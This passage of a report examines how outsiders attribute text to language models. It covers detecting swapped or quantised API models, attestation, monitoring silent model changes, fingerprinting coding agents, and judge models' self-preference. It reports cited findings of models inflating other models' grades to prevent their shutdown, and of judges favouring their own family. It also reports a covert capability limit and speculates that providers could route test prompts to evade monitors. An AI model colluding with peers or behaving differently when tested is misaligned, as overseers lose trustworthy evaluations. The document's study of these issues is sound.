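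A lightly quantised copy is close to the original in both respects, which is why the 8-bit versions are hard to detect. This kind of swap may also harm the buyer least, though small average differences can hide larger ones on particular tasks.

None of these studies measured whether swaps become harder to detect as both the real model and the substitute improve. Miao and colleagues report high detection rates for models from 2026, which suggests that at least full swaps can still be detected. Post-training that narrows the range of a model's answers could even make swaps easier to detect, unless the real model and the substitute end up giving the same answers.

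### Proof from the hardware

Statistical tests infer the model from its behaviour, but a buyer can get more direct evidence if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts the MMD and rank tests with checks in which the buyer and provider share the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software draws. A buyer with the seed and a trusted copy of the model can repeat a request and compare the answers token by token, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. This check still requires running the model a second time.

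A provider could use a cryptographic proof to show that a particular model produced an answer, but such proofs have been far too slow for language models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition network.

Hardware attestation, which Cai and colleagues evaluated as a remedy for swapped models, is a more practical option. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the owner cannot read or alter. When the model starts, the hardware computes a digest of the software and weights and signs it with a key built into the chip. The buyer checks the signature and compares the digest with the one published for the genuine model. Changing a single weight changes the digest, so an 8-bit copy that passes every statistical test would fail this check. If the protected software also signs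 each answer, any answers the provider gets from another model will be unsigned.

This protection requires chips that support it, and encrypting data as it moves between them takes time. Someone has to inspect the software and publish a new digest after every update, because a harmless bug fix changes the digest just as a swap does. The buyer must trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way to extract the chip's keys. A digest of the weights alone would not reveal the problem suspected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the right model may have run with the wrong settings, so the signed record has to cover the settings and the system prompt too.

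Attestation suits companies that host open-weight models, since anyone can compute the correct digest from the public files. It is harder to apply to shadow APIs that sell access to GPT or Gemini. An honest reseller only forwards requests and has no weights to attest, so the signature would have to come from OpenAI or Google and pass through the reseller unchanged. Developers that prohibit resale have little reason to provide signatures for resellers to pass on.

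## Can attribution help to monitor models after release?

A safety evaluation applies only to the version of a model that the evaluators tested, and a developer can change a model after release without changing its name. A monitor can notice a change by comparing the service's new answers with its earlier ones, without needing a trusted copy of the model or a signed digest. Attribution might also help investigators trace harmful text or an AI agent's actions to a model. It is also relevant when models judge each other's work, because a model that recognises its own writing might favour it.

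### Changes behind an unchanged name

Released models sometimes change by accident. In August 2025 a software update made Claude Opus 4.1 worse on some requests for 56.5 hours, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2025). InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic traced complaints from August and early September to three infrastructure bugs, and said that it never reduces quality because of demand or time of day. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. They also list three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or a bad update altered the system prompt of xAI's Grok on X.

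Other changes are deliberate. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a router in ChatGPT that could send individual messages about sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model. The Decoder reports that the switch was obvious only if users asked ChatGPT about it.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. An AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes that the company made in March and April. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which it announced in the product, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to write less. Its internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. A broader set of tests later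 showed that one line of the instructions had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

The clearest case of deliberate concealment is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, a safety document, that the model would give weaker help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the possible methods included changing the user's prompt, a small amount of extra training, and steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by shifting its internal numerical values.

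After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, and flagged requests now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had hidden the restriction because a hidden safeguard can be narrower and quicker to release than a visible one, which has to be robust because users can probe it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### How small a change can outsiders detect?

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with their answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these numbers to monitor services with a prompt consisting of the single letter "x". The numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the server processes each request alongside others. The researchers therefore averaged each token's log probability over many requests and compared two periods:

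S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's averages in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 before a change and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 after it, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3, or 0.2.

In tests on small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one weight update from one training example. A LoRA update was harder to detect because it moved the weights about 3,000 times less in one step. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

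The researchers then checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, one was on xAI's 14, and 34 affected open-weight models. They counted only large shifts on these live services, with S above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so the lack of alarms at OpenAI doesn't rule out changes as small as those they detected in the laboratory. When they asked companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

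Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model services, returned log probabilities. The 2026 method of Chauvin and colleagues needs only the answers. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, then asks for answers at a temperature near zero. If the scores of the two tokens differ by d, the model picks the higher one with probability

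p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose that an update to the model raises one of two tied scores by 0.01. At T = 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.2%, but at T = 0.002 it rises to 99.3%. A tiny change in the weights can thus turn an even mixture of two answers into a single repeated answer.

The monitor checks five such prompts three times each. An unchanged model with perfect ties would give the same token all three times on each of the five prompts in only about one check in a thousand. In laboratory tests, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87.

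Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, a public changelog confirms that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B.

A monitor can raise an alarm even when the model hasn't changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check and compares the embeddings of the answers with those from an earlier check. When it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Another host's version of Kimi K2 triggered an alarm at nearly every check, while Moonshot's own version triggered none.

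In a controlled trial, this monitor detected a switch to an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5 14B at the next check, although the one-off audits in the previous section mostly missed 8-bit copies. The monitor used more requests than those audits and compared the server with itself, which removes differences between machines. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

These results concern changes that affect every request. By the 1/q² rule from the previous section, detecting a fault that affects 16% of requests would take about 39 times as many samples, and detecting one that affects 0.03% would take about 11 million times as many. A monitor that sent only the letter "x" would presumably never have triggered Fable 5's hidden restriction. Tests of Anthropic's API would also have missed the Claude Code problems, because those problems did not affect the API. A monitor therefore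 has to test the product people use, on the kind of task that matters.

None of these studies measured whether more capable models are harder to monitor in this way. The statistics are simple, so a more capable attributor would add little. Hidden reasoning has been shown to be an obstacle, because the tied-token method failed on two endpoints that didn't show the first tokens the model generated. A provider might also learn to recognise test prompts and send only those to the old model, which better classifiers would make easier, but this is speculation.

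More capable models can help a company monitor its own systems. Anthropic later gave two models the code changes that caused the Claude Code bug, along with the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, although this is only one case.

### Tracing harmful content and agents

Anthropic based its accusations of distillation on its records of accounts and queries. Such records can identify the account that made a request and show what else that account requested. Attributing a text found elsewhere can indicate only which model produced it, but that is still useful for deciding which company to ask for its records.

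The frontier attributors in earlier sections worked with essays, stories and articles, but agents mostly produce short messages, tool calls (structured commands to other software) and edits to existing code. These leave the model fewer free choices, because a tool call has to use the right command name and format, and a code edit has to fit the names and conventions of the surrounding program. The table applies the earlier formula for two equally likely models, with an average of 0.02 nats of evidence per freely chosen token and none for the rest. The token counts are invented.

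| Output | Tokens | Free tokens | Chance of naming the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.08% |
| Code edit | 200 | 80 | 19% |
| Short message | 50 | 50 | 24% |
| One tool call | 50 | 10 | 38% |
| 200 tool calls by one agent | 10,000 | 2,000 | under 0.001% |

The last row shows why an investigator should combine all of an agent's actions where possible. Its estimate is optimistic because an agent repeats itself, so the calls are not independent. The investigator also has to know that the same agent made all the calls, which usually requires a log.

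Programming agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project with a written explanation. A pull request contains more text than a tool call. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) measured 41 features of 33,580 pull requests by five agents, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code. A classifier identified the agent with an F-score of 0.972.

*AgenTag* (2026) used the same number of agent-written pull requests from the same collection and found that attribution relied almost entirely on the explanations and commit messages (short notes on each change), and little on the code. Bisztray, Guo and their colleagues did find strong fingerprints in code, but their models wrote whole programs for set tasks, which leaves more choices open than changing part of someone else's project.

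AgenTag had an F-score of 0.96 when each agent was weighted by its number of pull requests, but only 0.84 when all agents counted equally, so it did worse on the rarer ones. For example, both averages would result if AgenTag scored 0.97 on each of four common agents and 0.32 on a fifth that made 2% of the pull requests. An investigation may well concern a rare agent, and AgenTag was weakest at learning to recognise a new agent from a few examples.

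Both studies identify a product rather than the model inside it. Cursor and Copilot let users choose among models from several companies, so part of the fingerprint may come from the product's instructions for writing pull requests. Anyone who changes those instructions could change the fingerprint. Neither paper reports testing its method against deliberate evasion.

Greater capability has measurably helped the monitor with long texts, as the improvement from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 showed. None of these studies measured its effect for agents' actions. A more capable agent might follow a project's style more closely and leave less evidence per edit, but it might also take on longer tasks and leave more evidence in total.

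### Models that judge other models

Developers increasingly use language models to grade answers and review other models' work. If a judge can tell which model wrote an answer, removing the model's name may not make the review fair. Dietrich studied this problem in a system that rates the credibility of political statements. Three models argue a critical, a balanced and a charitable view, and a supervisor program turns the result into a grade from A to E. Dietrich cites work by Potter and colleagues (2026) in which models inflated other models' scores to keep them from being shut down.

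In the recognition experiment described earlier, the models analysed each of 55 statements five times. The statements ranged from economic claims to insults aimed at the AI system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 70% accurate without examples, well above the 25% expected by chance. Llama 3.3 70B was about 20% to 24% accurate in a smaller sample, no better than guessing.

| Source of the analysis | Texts that Claude recognised |
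|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.2% |
| Mistral Large | 43.6% |

Dietrich takes Claude's score of 79.1% as tentative evidence that it recognises its own writing. But Claude recognised Gemini's writing more often, so it had no special advantage with its own. The reported scores imply that it answered "Claude" for about 27% of the texts, close to the true share of 25%, so it wasn't labelling every text as its own. The experiment measured only recognition, so it can't show whether a model grades another model's work more favourably when it recognises the author.

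*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own texts to some extent. The better a model was at this, the more strongly it preferred its own texts when grading. That correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. As *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out, a strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better.

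*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for quality by comparing how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. If a judge ranks its answer first and the others give it an average rank of 2.5, the bias is 1.5 places. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even when the models' names were hidden. Showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase. They conclude that the judges prefer their own kind of output, but not because they recognise it. The result doesn't quite rule out recognition, because a name would add little information for a judge that already recognises its own style.

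*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic clues by having models judge selections instead of prose. Judges first seemed to prefer their own selections, but the preference was no longer significant after the study controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was. Labels marking a selection as the judge's own or another model's did bias the scores. A judge's scores can therefore depend on who it takes the author to be, even if much of the apparent self-preference in other studies has different causes.

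A judge from another company may still be biased towards a model it evaluates. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. A Claude judge might therefore favour Kimi K3, whose prose three frontier models mistook for Claude's.

Claude's advantage over Llama suggests that stronger models are better at recognising authors, though familiarity could also explain it. An operator could use this skill to check whether anonymous answers are really anonymous, but a model acting as a judge could also use it to favour answers from its own family. These studies did not measure whether the most capable models of 2026 favour their own family more than weaker models do. Dietrich's suggestion that a model might behave differently once it recognises its peers is speculation.

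Dietrich recommends paraphrasing the answers before another model sees them. Paraphrasing alone may not be enough, since Modarres and colleagues could still identify the source of most paraphrased texts. An operator can test whether paraphrasing hides the source before relying on it, and the test needs few resources, since Dietrich's small classifier reached an F-score of 0.977 with about 440 training texts.
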